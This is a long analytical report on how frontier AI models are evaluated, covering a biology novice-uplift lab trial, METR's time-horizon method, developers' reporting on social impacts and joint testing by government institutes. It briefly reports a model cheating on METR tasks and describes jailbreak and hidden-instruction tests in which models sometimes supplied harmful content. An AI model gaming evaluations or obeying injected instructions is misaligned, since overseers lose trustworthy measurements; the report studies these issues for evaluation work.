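AI developers helped fund this trial of their own products through the Frontier Model Forum. Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation also funded it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design.

### How many people a trial needs

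The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Much lower completion rates made the trial too small. The usual formula for comparing two success rates shows why:

n = [a × √(2p(1 − p)) + c × √(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))]² / (p2 − p1)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, p1 and p2 are the success rates without and with the model, and p is their average. The value of a depends on how often the researchers will accept a false alarm, and c depends on the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, a is 1.96, and for 80% power, c is 0.84.

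If models doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, p would be 9.9%, the first term in the brackets 0.828 and the second 0.353. Squaring their sum gives 1.395, and dividing that by 0.066² gives about 320 people per group, or 640 in total. A one-sided test, which the trial used, checks only for improvement and would need about 250 per group. With the trial's expected success rates, a one-sided test and 90% power, the formula gives 75 per group, as the trial planned.

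The required number rises quickly as the effect gets smaller:

| Success without models | Success with models | Ratio | People needed per group (two-sided test, 80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | About 70 |
| 6.6% | 19.8% | 3 | About 100 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 2 | About 320 |
| 6.6% | 9.24% | 1.4 | About 1,640 |

Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, equivalent to a rise in completion from 6.6% to about 12.4%. The trial would have missed an effect of that size almost two times in three.

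Participants attended 37 sessions on average, so the trial used roughly 22,600 hours of their time. A trial of 640 people with the same attendance would use about 95,000 hours. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, paying those participants would cost $1.9 million, before the cost of the laboratory, staff and materials.

Future trials could cost less if their main outcome were how far each participant got, because they would also get information from people who never finish and could use fewer participants. The researchers recorded this too, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. But getting further matters less for security if people still get stuck before the end.

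### What the null result shows

For the core tasks, the group with models succeeded 0.79 times as often as the other group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This difference is not statistically significant, but that does not show that the models were useless, because the data fit anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

The trial does rule out some of the more alarming success rates for novices using mid-2025 models. With 4 successes out of 77, a standard 95% interval is about 2% to 13%. That excludes the 40.4% that the researchers had assumed and the 27% that biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted in a companion survey. Most similar novices given eight weeks and those models would have failed.

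The implications for a real attempt to cause harm are less clear. The trial was easier in some ways than a real attempt would be, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they could not study outside the sessions, and a determined person might learn to use the models better. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

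Computer-based studies have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had used only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because accuracy on a computer and success in a laboratory are different measures. Still, anyone who relied on the computer study alone would probably overestimate how much models help in the laboratory.

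One explanation is that practical work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing something and find hard to write down. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis for SecureBio and the US research organisation RAND, suggests that bad advice was also to blame. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks, looking at a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer before one of the practical tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having passed this step, of whom 12 (21%) went on to complete the task. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a workable plan in their last attempt. Measured against those 29, the success rate for the practical part could be as high as 41%.

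Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people with a bad plan might have failed anyway. They also found that 2026 models avoid several of the mid-2025 models' consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. The trial is therefore weak evidence about current models and probably understates how much they would help.

### How METR fits a time horizon

To measure time horizons, METR has people do the tasks once and compares every model with their times, so it doesn't need to recruit new participants for each model. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work through tasks as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI.

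METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes 4 hours and another takes 16, the geometric mean is 8 hours, while the ordinary average is 10. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time.

The original suite in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded it to 228, ranging from software actions that take seconds to research problems that take most of a day or longer. A model attempts each task several times, typically six to eight. METR then fits the curve that relates a model's success rate to the length of the task, by choosing the horizon h and the slope b that give the highest value of:

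L = Σ w × [S × log(p) + (1 − S) × log(1 − p)]

For each task, S is the share of attempts that succeeded and p is the success rate that the curve predicts. L is highest when the predictions match the results as closely as the shape of the curve allows. The weight w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so nine variations on one problem count as much as three unrelated tasks. To calculate a confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples of task families, tasks and attempts, and refits the curve each time.

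The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/b). METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of February 2026, imply an h of about 12 hours and a b of about 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours. A model that completes half of 12-hour tasks can therefore still be unreliable on tasks that take an afternoon.

### Why a few long tasks decide the result

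With a slope of 0.6, the predicted success rate falls slowly, from 50% on 12-hour tasks to 40% on 24-hour tasks. A small error in the success rate therefore produces a large error in the horizon. If Opus 4.6's true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would be about 24 hours.

METR had few tasks to distinguish these possibilities. Only 5 of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites The Decoder, and none takes more than 30 hours. With five tasks, a model that goes from always failing one to always passing it raises its average success rate by 20 percentage points. METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Cheating can shrink the sample further, as it did for GPT-5.6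 Sol.

In March 2026, METR (2026) examined how much its own choices affected the results. When it excluded publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were better than the real ones. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallow, and with few long tasks to constrain the other end, the shallow curve crossed the 50% line at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so it crossed the line at a shorter length.

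The human times are uncertain too. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, and estimated the rest. About 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, so a task listed as 16 hours might take 4 hours or 64. The longest listed times are more likely to be overestimates. METR calculates that correcting for this could reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but considers the correction very uncertain.

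Other corrections go the opposite way. The pseudonymous analysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking account of people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time was more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation. It could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

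Even a stable doubling time can mislead if some doublings are easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

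Adding long tasks makes estimates more precise. When METR increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could complete almost all of its tasks.

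METR published a replacement nine months later. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluate public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none useful. If METR estimated how long humans take on most of the new long tasks, as it did for the old ones, the new horizons will have some of the same uncertainty.

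Longer tasks also may not resemble ordinary work. METR's earlier tasks had clear instructions and could be marked by a computer, whereas much real work involves other people and vague goals. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing far shorter tasks in practice than METR's chart suggests. This objection applies more to forecasts based on the chart than to METR, which warns against reading a time horizon as the length of job that AI can take over. Outsiders depend on the companies to release the data needed to measure the gap between the chart and practice.

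### Why organisations rarely repeat these measurements

Cost is a bigger obstacle for laboratory trials than for long tasks. If METR wanted three successful human attempts at each of thirty 40-hour tasks, it would need 3,600 hours of skilled labour, or one person working full-time for about two years, plus the time spent on failed attempts. That is expensive, but METR could use the results for every later model until the tasks became too easy. A laboratory trial would have to be repeated for each generation of models, and would take thousands of hours of participants' time each time it was run. Reusing the old internet-only group would save money, but the comparison would no longer be randomised, and the two groups might differ in other ways.

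Published costs are scarce. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says each of its main workstreams could use about $5 million in 2026, but that figure is a funding request and covers much more than building tasks.

Recruitment is probably the greater difficulty for long tasks. Active Site enrolled 153 novices, close to its target of 160, mostly undergraduates from around Boston. METR needs professionals who can spare several days for one task and are skilled enough to finish it. It also needs researchers to design tasks and check suspicious results. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. More funding would therefore help a laboratory trial more directly than it would help METR.

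Human trials are delayed much more than evaluations on day-long tasks. Once the tasks exist, METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. Even so, it has not kept up with new models, and its public page has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent ones without a time horizon. The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after the last session, long enough for time horizons to nearly triple if they double every four months.

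Results from a trial will therefore describe models that developers have already replaced. Two of the developers released new models during the trial, and the researchers gave participants access to them partway through. Automated tests give results for new models much sooner. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in interpreting laboratory data and compared the company's new GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same day, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work.

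Researchers could get more from each trial by reusing its transcripts. They can put the questions that participants asked in 2025 to each new model and check whether its advice has improved. This costs far less than a trial, and a large improvement would be a good reason to pay for another one. Only a new trial could show whether novices would follow the better advice and succeed.

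## Social impacts: bias, privacy, energy use and labour

The public record on how models affect society is patchy, often for reasons that have little to do with cost. Human trials are rare because they are slow and expensive, but many tests of social effects are fairly quick and cheap. For example, a researcher can check a chatbot for stereotypes with a few thousand prompts and an ordinary account.

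*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), published in the proceedings of ICML 2026, is the most detailed survey of that record. The researchers belong to EvalEval, the coalition that later produced *Evaluation Cards*. They collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, mostly academic papers and leaderboards. Developers helped produce 37 of the later sources, and outsiders produced the other 211 on their own. The researchers also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models.

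They looked for seven subjects:

- bias, meaning stereotypes and demeaning portrayals of social groups
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance, where a model works less well for some groups or languages
- privacy, including whether a model repeats personal data from its training
- environmental costs
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

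Effects that depend on how people use a model, such as changes in trust or inequality, were outside the study.

### How the scoring works

Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject, according to how much detail it gave. The table shows invented examples for two of the subjects. The scoring rules for energy differ slightly, because a developer that names its hardware gives readers a basis for estimating energy use.

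| Score | Bias | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention | No mention |
| 1 | "Our model may reproduce stereotypes" | The type of chip and the length of training, with no energy figure |
| 2 | A score on a named stereotype benchmark, with no account of how the developer ran it | "Training emitted 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide", with no method |
| 3 | The score, the prompts, the marking method and the test's limits | The emissions, the electricity used and the method of calculation |

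Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. When two of them independently scored the same 390 items, they agreed exactly 85% of the time and differed by more than one point in only 4% of cases, so the scores are fairly consistent. A developer that admitted it had not tested for something would also have received 0, but the researchers found no such admission.

The scale measures how much detail is reported about an evaluation, not whether the evaluation is valid. A bias test that recognises only men and women would miss any harm to non-binary people, but it could still score 3 if its report described it fully. A high score means that readers have enough information to notice such flaws.

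### Developers' reports and outsiders' papers

Developers scored 0.77 on average, and third parties scored 2.64. Reuel and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between developers, countries and years, and the gap remained in six of the seven subjects. For the seventh, labour, they had no third-party evaluations to compare. The gap was smallest for financial costs, where a developer's odds of reaching any given score were about a ninth of a third party's, compared with about a hundredth for unequal performance.

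Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They found outside papers by searching for each subject by name, and kept only those that had passed peer review. A paper about bias can hardly score 0 on bias, and peer reviewers usually insist on a description of the methods. But the researchers included developers' release reports whatever they covered, and gave them a 0 on every subject they left out.

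The published data allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The 186 release reports have 186 × 7 = 1,302 scores between them, of which 873 are zeros. Their average is 0.56. (The published figure of 0.77 seems to include studies that developers released later, which tend to be more thorough.) Leaving out the zeros gives:

0.56 × 1,302 / 429 = 1.7

When developers address a subject, they typically give something between a passing mention and a result without its method. Outsiders still score higher, but by about 0.9 points instead of 2.1. More than half of the 2.1-point gap comes from subjects that developers left out.

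Leaving out those zeros is too generous to developers, since their failure to report is a finding. It is fairer to give outsiders 0 as well on any subject where nobody had evaluated a developer's models, as the researchers' figures for individual developers do. On these figures, outsiders average 1.66 for Anthropic's models, compared with 0.51 for Anthropic's own reports. For AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that attracts much less research, the averages are 0.43 and 0.29. Even this comparison favours outsiders, because one good paper on any of a developer's models counts as coverage, while the developer has to report again with every release. Outsiders appear to publish more detail, but their advantage is much smaller than the headline averages suggest, and it nearly disappears for a developer that few people study.

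### Less reporting over time

Comparing developers with their own past avoids most of these problems. The table shows yearly averages, calculated from the study's quarterly averages and weighted by the number of releases.

| Year of release | Releases | Environmental costs | Bias | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
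| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Some of the decline may be due to new developers that never reported much, but Reuel and colleagues also found a decline within individual companies. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for its early models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for the most recent release in the study. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

The evidence is stronger for energy than for bias. In the third quarter of 2025, the average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, though that quarter had only 11 releases. The average for environmental costs fell again, to 0.18.

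*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also found companies disclosing less. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. That drop is hard to interpret because the researchers replaced many questions and made some stricter. A clearer sign is that AI21 Labs disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

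Newer models have not obviously reversed the trend. AI News reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model in Stanford's 2026 AI Index with published results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks it tracks. By contrast, almost every frontier developer publishes results on capability benchmarks.

### Why developers leave these subjects out

One company employee told Reuel and colleagues in an interview that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

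Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage testing, depending on the subject. Businesses do not want a chatbot that insults their customers, so developers test for toxic output, and they cover sensitive content more often than any other subject. Energy figures have no such commercial use and can embarrass the company. Another employee called the environment "a touchy subject" that companies prefer not to report on. An interviewee said that their company plays down bias because of the political climate.

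Several people also mentioned a lack of good methods. An employee who develops evaluations said that most of the seven subjects have no meaningful tests and that designing new ones takes a long time. Someone at a non-profit said the organisation did not have enough research staff.

Ten interviews can show that these motives exist, but not how common they are. The researchers found participants through their own contacts. Seven of the ten were in the United States, and only five worked at companies. The interviewers also showed participants charts of the trends before asking for explanations, which may have encouraged them to find reasons for a decline they had not noticed.

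Other data support the commercial explanation. If companies disclose what their customers ask about, those that sell mainly to other businesses should disclose more, because business customers can ask detailed questions before signing a contract. Stanford CRFM found that four such companies averaged about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing the data, labour and computing power behind their models.

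A shortage of methods or staff is a less convincing explanation for the lack of reporting on energy use. Companies usually have far more money than academic developers and non-profits, yet they averaged 0.59 on environmental costs, compared with 1.50 for academic developers and 1.33 for non-profits. The explanation is more plausible for privacy, which 83% of release reports leave out. To confirm that a model has memorised somebody's personal data, evaluators need to know what was in its training data and be able to distinguish a memorised detail from a lucky guess.

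### What outsiders can measure without the company

The table shows how often developers leave out each subject, how many outside evaluations the researchers scored, and what an outsider would need to evaluate it. One outside paper can account for many evaluations because it may test dozens of models.

| Subject | Release reports that leave it out | Third-party evaluations | What an outsider needs |
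|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 | The model |
| Bias | 67% | 465 | The model |
| Unequal performance | 65% | 386 | The model |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 | The model, and ideally its training data |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 | The company's spending |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 | Hardware, electricity and location data |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 | Contracts, pay and working conditions |

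Outsiders can study the first three subjects through the public interface, and these account for 82% of the third-party evaluations.

Outsiders can't fully evaluate financial costs without the company's data. They can work out what it costs a customer to complete a task, but they can't see what the developer spent on chips, staff and data. Outsiders averaged 1.0 on financial costs for each of nine developers, including Google, Anthropic and Alibaba. On bias, they averaged 2.8 for those three companies, a difference that is unlikely to reflect the researchers' skill.

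Energy is more complicated. A simple estimate of the energy and carbon emissions from training uses two equations:

energy = number of chips × hours × average power per chip × overhead for cooling and other equipment

carbon emissions = energy × emissions per unit of electricity

For a closed model, which customers can use but not download, the developer may not publish any of these numbers. If an outsider's guesses for the number of chips, the hours and the power per chip are each double the true value, the energy estimate will be eight times the true figure.

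Emissions can be very uncertain even when energy use is known fairly well. In a 2024 disclosure, AI21 Labs put its energy use at between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours, but its emissions at between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is roughly 4 grams per kilowatt-hour at the low end, which would mean almost carbon-free electricity, and 400 at the high end, which would mean a supply that relies heavily on fossil fuels. So most of the uncertainty probably concerned where the electricity came from. Even developers may struggle to find this out. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that some of the companies that rent computing power to developers will not reveal a data centre's postcode.

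Anyone can download an open model's files, so outsiders can run the model on their own computers and measure the electricity it uses. The study includes 18 third-party evaluations of environmental impact for Alibaba, whose models in the sample were all open, and none for Anthropic, whose models were all closed. However, these measurements can't show how much energy was used to train a model.

Labour is the least covered subject. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mention the people who label data or moderate content, and the researchers found no third-party evaluations. Outside researchers have interviewed such workers and written standards for their fair treatment, but it is difficult to connect the workers with a particular model. Developers often outsource this work, and an outsider would have to know how many people worked on the model, where they were and what they did. Wan and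 colleagues ask companies about pay, location and protections for the people behind their five largest sources of human-made data. Similar questions had been asked before, and Bommasani found in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that companies disclosed little about this area in the index's first two editions.

### What more grants could pay for

A university with a $1 million foundation grant to study social impacts could use it to write better bias tests, run them, and repeat them whenever a major developer released a new model. It could also test models that nobody has examined, and it would not need anyone's permission to do any of this.

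If the university spent the same money, or even ten times as much, on energy, it would learn more about running open models and could refine its guesses about closed ones, but it could not measure the energy used in a developer's data centre. Spending either amount on labour would let it interview more workers, but it would not learn which of them had helped to build which model.

The developer, by contrast, already has invoices for computing power and contracts with its data suppliers, so disclosing basic figures would cost it little compared with training the model. But it lacks a reason to publish them. Customers, public pressure or a legal duty to disclose could give it one.

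Reuel and colleagues recommend several kinds of help for developers, including standard reporting templates, shared tools for recording energy use, and legal protection for those that report in good faith. These would help a small developer that wants to report but doesn't know how. They would probably do less for a company like AI21 Labs, which stopped reporting after it had already worked out its figures once.

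Grants would become useful again once developers disclosed their energy use, because somebody would have to check the figures. An outside engineer could test whether a developer's figure is consistent with its hardware and training time.

### Popular models get most of the attention

Outside evaluators concentrate on a few developers, even when they need nothing from the company. Reuel and colleagues found the most third-party evaluations for US models, followed by Chinese ones, and think this is mainly because those models are popular.

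Third-party evaluations are more concentrated than a comparison of countries shows. Across all seven subjects, the study counts 242 for Google's models, 216 for Alibaba's and 184 for Anthropic's. Two other Chinese developers, Baidu and iFLYTEK, have three each, and G42, of the United Arab Emirates, has one. Chinese models as a group look well studied largely because researchers test Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models.

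iFLYTEK's own reports do not fill the gap. The company scored 0 on every subject for all three of its releases in the sample. Somebody choosing one of its models would find almost no public evidence about bias or privacy from any source. xAI also scored 0 on everything, but its models are much better known outside their home market, so outsiders have more reason to examine them.

The real imbalance may be worse than the measured one, because models that nobody had ranked or reviewed were less likely to be included. The researchers built their list of models partly from leaderboards and existing transparency projects.

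Concentrating on popular models makes some sense, because a flaw in a model with hundreds of millions of users can harm more people. But a model with few users worldwide may still be the main one in a particular language or public service. Government institutes have begun to test across languages for related reasons. Outsiders can run an existing bias test on another model fairly cheaply, so the lack of testing on less popular models is one of the gaps that modest grants could close.

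### Two groups of evaluators

The study leaves out much of the work described so far. Reuel and colleagues looked at evaluations that UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research had carried out with developers, but excluded them because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity.

That was a reasonable decision for a study of social impacts, and it shows how little the two kinds of work overlap. Evaluators with early access to models mostly study severe risks, as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol. University researchers do much of the work on bias and unequal performance, usually after release. UK AISI has also done some work on social impacts, so the separation isn't complete.

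Specialisation has clear advantages. Few people can judge whether a model gives useful advice on virology, and those who can may not be good at designing a test for stereotypes. Bias researchers also do not need a model that will answer dangerous biology questions.

Findings about social impacts usually come too late to affect a release. Developers' own follow-up studies can also be slow. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model, and environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large took six months to a year and a half. By then, many customers had already chosen a model.

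Both groups also miss some subjects. Health and mental-health advice, for example, had no outside tester in the GPT-5.6 system card and is not one of the seven subjects in the social-impact study.

Bias tests, at least, could easily be run before release. They already exist, run automatically, and work on unreleased models. A developer that already gives a biology evaluator a week with a new model could give a bias researcher the same week, with the ordinary safeguards left on.

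## How government institutes share testing between countries

Government institutes are among the few outsiders that test models before release, and some also examine how models behave in languages such as Farsi and Kiswahili. Most countries have no such institute, and an institute without agreements with developers can test models only after release. What other countries learn about a new model therefore depends partly on how the institutes divide their work and what they share.

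### What a state body can add

A state body's clearest advantage is access to secret information. To judge whether a model could help somebody attack a power station, evaluators need to know who might try and what currently stops them. UK AISI notes that this analysis often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors and paths to harm, which state-backed evaluators can use when they design tests. A private company may employ equally good hackers, but it has to guess at some of this information. But outsiders can't check a conclusion that rests on classified evidence.

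In UK AISI's cyber tests, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol usually completed a simulated attack on a company network. Anyone can understand that result, but knowing what real attackers can already do helps a government judge how much the model would add.

Early access is less distinctive, because METR, SecureBio and others get it too. Governments get it mostly through voluntary arrangements, which developers can refuse. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, lists voluntary testing agreements between CAISI and five developers: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that created a voluntary framework for the US government to test frontier models.

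An institute can download and test a model without the developer's cooperation if the developer has released its weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run the model). Organisations outside government can do this too, as METR has with DeepSeek and Qwen models. But a government institute can compare such a model with unreleased ones it has tested under its agreements. It also has to decide which models are worth testing. In its first year, UK AISI concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the state of the art, and acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems.

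### From AI safety to measurement

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It announced a joint statement on risk assessment, the results of its first joint test and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. NIST is the US standards agency that includes CAISI.

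In late 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK and US had already dropped "Safety" from their institutes' names that year. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The UK is coordinating the Network's work in 2026. India has an institute but is not a member.

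The new name reflects a narrower focus on how to test models well. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, summarises a meeting in San Diego in 2025. Members agreed that others should be able to repeat an evaluation from its report, and that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. They did not settle how much information to share about dangerous capabilities, or whether every evaluation should start from a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm.

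### Three joint exercises

The US, the UK and Singapore led the first exercise, a pilot in October and November 2024. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions in fourteen languages. NIST acknowledges that the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to distinguish good models from better ones. The institutes accepted this because they wanted to learn how to run a test together, and their technical staff met weekly to do so. The US ran the multilingual part and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

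Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025, with Japan as co-lead, and the UK led a separate cybersecurity strand. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the multilingual results. The institutes translated about 700 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, although some translations were incomplete. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

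Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Kiswahili, Telugu and several other languages, a model sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

The institutes had a third AI model judge every response and native speakers check its judgements. The two disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). Some of the human markers also changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and the institutes added a "not applicable" category for answers that fitted neither label. Translation also caused problems. For example, a translated prompt that keeps its English names mixes two languages, which makes it a less faithful test of either.

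The third exercise, in July 2025, moved from chatbots to agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. It added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. The better of the two models behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, and the other in about 23%.

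Marking was harder than in the second exercise. The two AI judges disagreed with human markers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Some disputes were about what counts as safe. For example, when an agent started on a malicious request and then stopped to ask a question, people marked it as a failure and some judges marked it as a pass. People also disagreed with one another about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

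Even the use of "not applicable" affects the results, and some markers used it much more readily than others. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 156 tasks and the marker labels another 36 "not applicable" because they seem impossible to judge. The agent's pass rate is 38% if those 36 stay in the total, as they did under the exercise's formula, and 50% if they are excluded.

France objected to the instructions for the AI judges. The judges had to decide whether a task was malicious before rating how well the agent had handled it, although the evaluators already knew which tasks were malicious. In one case, the judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. France wrote a version of the instructions without this step and tried it on a model of its own.

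A low failure rate could also be misleading. Canada's team found that both models resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were less able to carry them out. The models often failed to operate the translated tools. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

The UK led the other strand, on cybersecurity. Together with Australia and the EU's AI Office, it ran two open-weight models on 119 hacking challenges, usually ten times each, changing one setting at a time. The results were published for a meeting of the Network in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

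Most changes made little difference, except that raising the temperature lowered one model's success rate. Seah and colleagues report this decline for Model E in their statistical analysis but for Model F in their summary. The testers also found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One challenge gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

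### When it helps to run a test twice

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no further joint exercise by the whole Network up to October 2026. Two members, Singapore and South Korea, have continued on their own. In June 2026, they published a test of whether agents leak data during ordinary office work, when nobody is trying to trick them. The two institutes agreed on 12 tasks, and each built its own software to run them (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). In Korea's version, the agent had to decide to consult a simulated user, while Singapore's software alternated automatically between the agent and the user. None of the three agents tested was both fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks.

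The institutes scored correctness and safety separately, using between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task. They left out a safety criterion if the agent never reached the relevant step, since an agent that fails to send an email can't leak anything in it. But an agent that gets far enough to face only two of ten safety criteria would then score 100% by meeting both, so the institutes also counted how many criteria they left out.

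These cases show that "duplication" covers several kinds of work:

| What the second institute does | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the same test with almost the same settings | Japan and Australia repeated Singapore's tests in Japanese and Mandarin in 2025 | Whether chance or the computing setup affected the result |
| Builds its own version of the same tasks | Singapore and South Korea, 2026 | Whether the result depends on one team's software |
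| Runs different tests on the same model | The US and UK institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024 | Abilities or weaknesses that one set of tests would miss |

NIST describes the o1 tests as "separate but complementary". Dividing the tests this way lets the institutes test more in a short period of early access, but neither institute confirms the other's findings.

An exact rerun takes little work and can show whether a result was a fluke, but it can't reveal a mistake in the test itself. A second institute that used the challenge with the wrong file name would get the same failure. Rebuilding the test could expose that kind of error, but it would take much more work.

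Reruns also become less useful fairly quickly. In the cyber strand, the uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Adding new tasks would often help more. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

Institutes with early access to the same model should therefore usually divide the tests between them and, before the release, repeat only those with results that are surprising or could change a decision. They can repeat less urgent tests afterwards. One country could also run the quick automated tests and another the slower expert tests that follow from them, but only if they were willing to share the results with each other.

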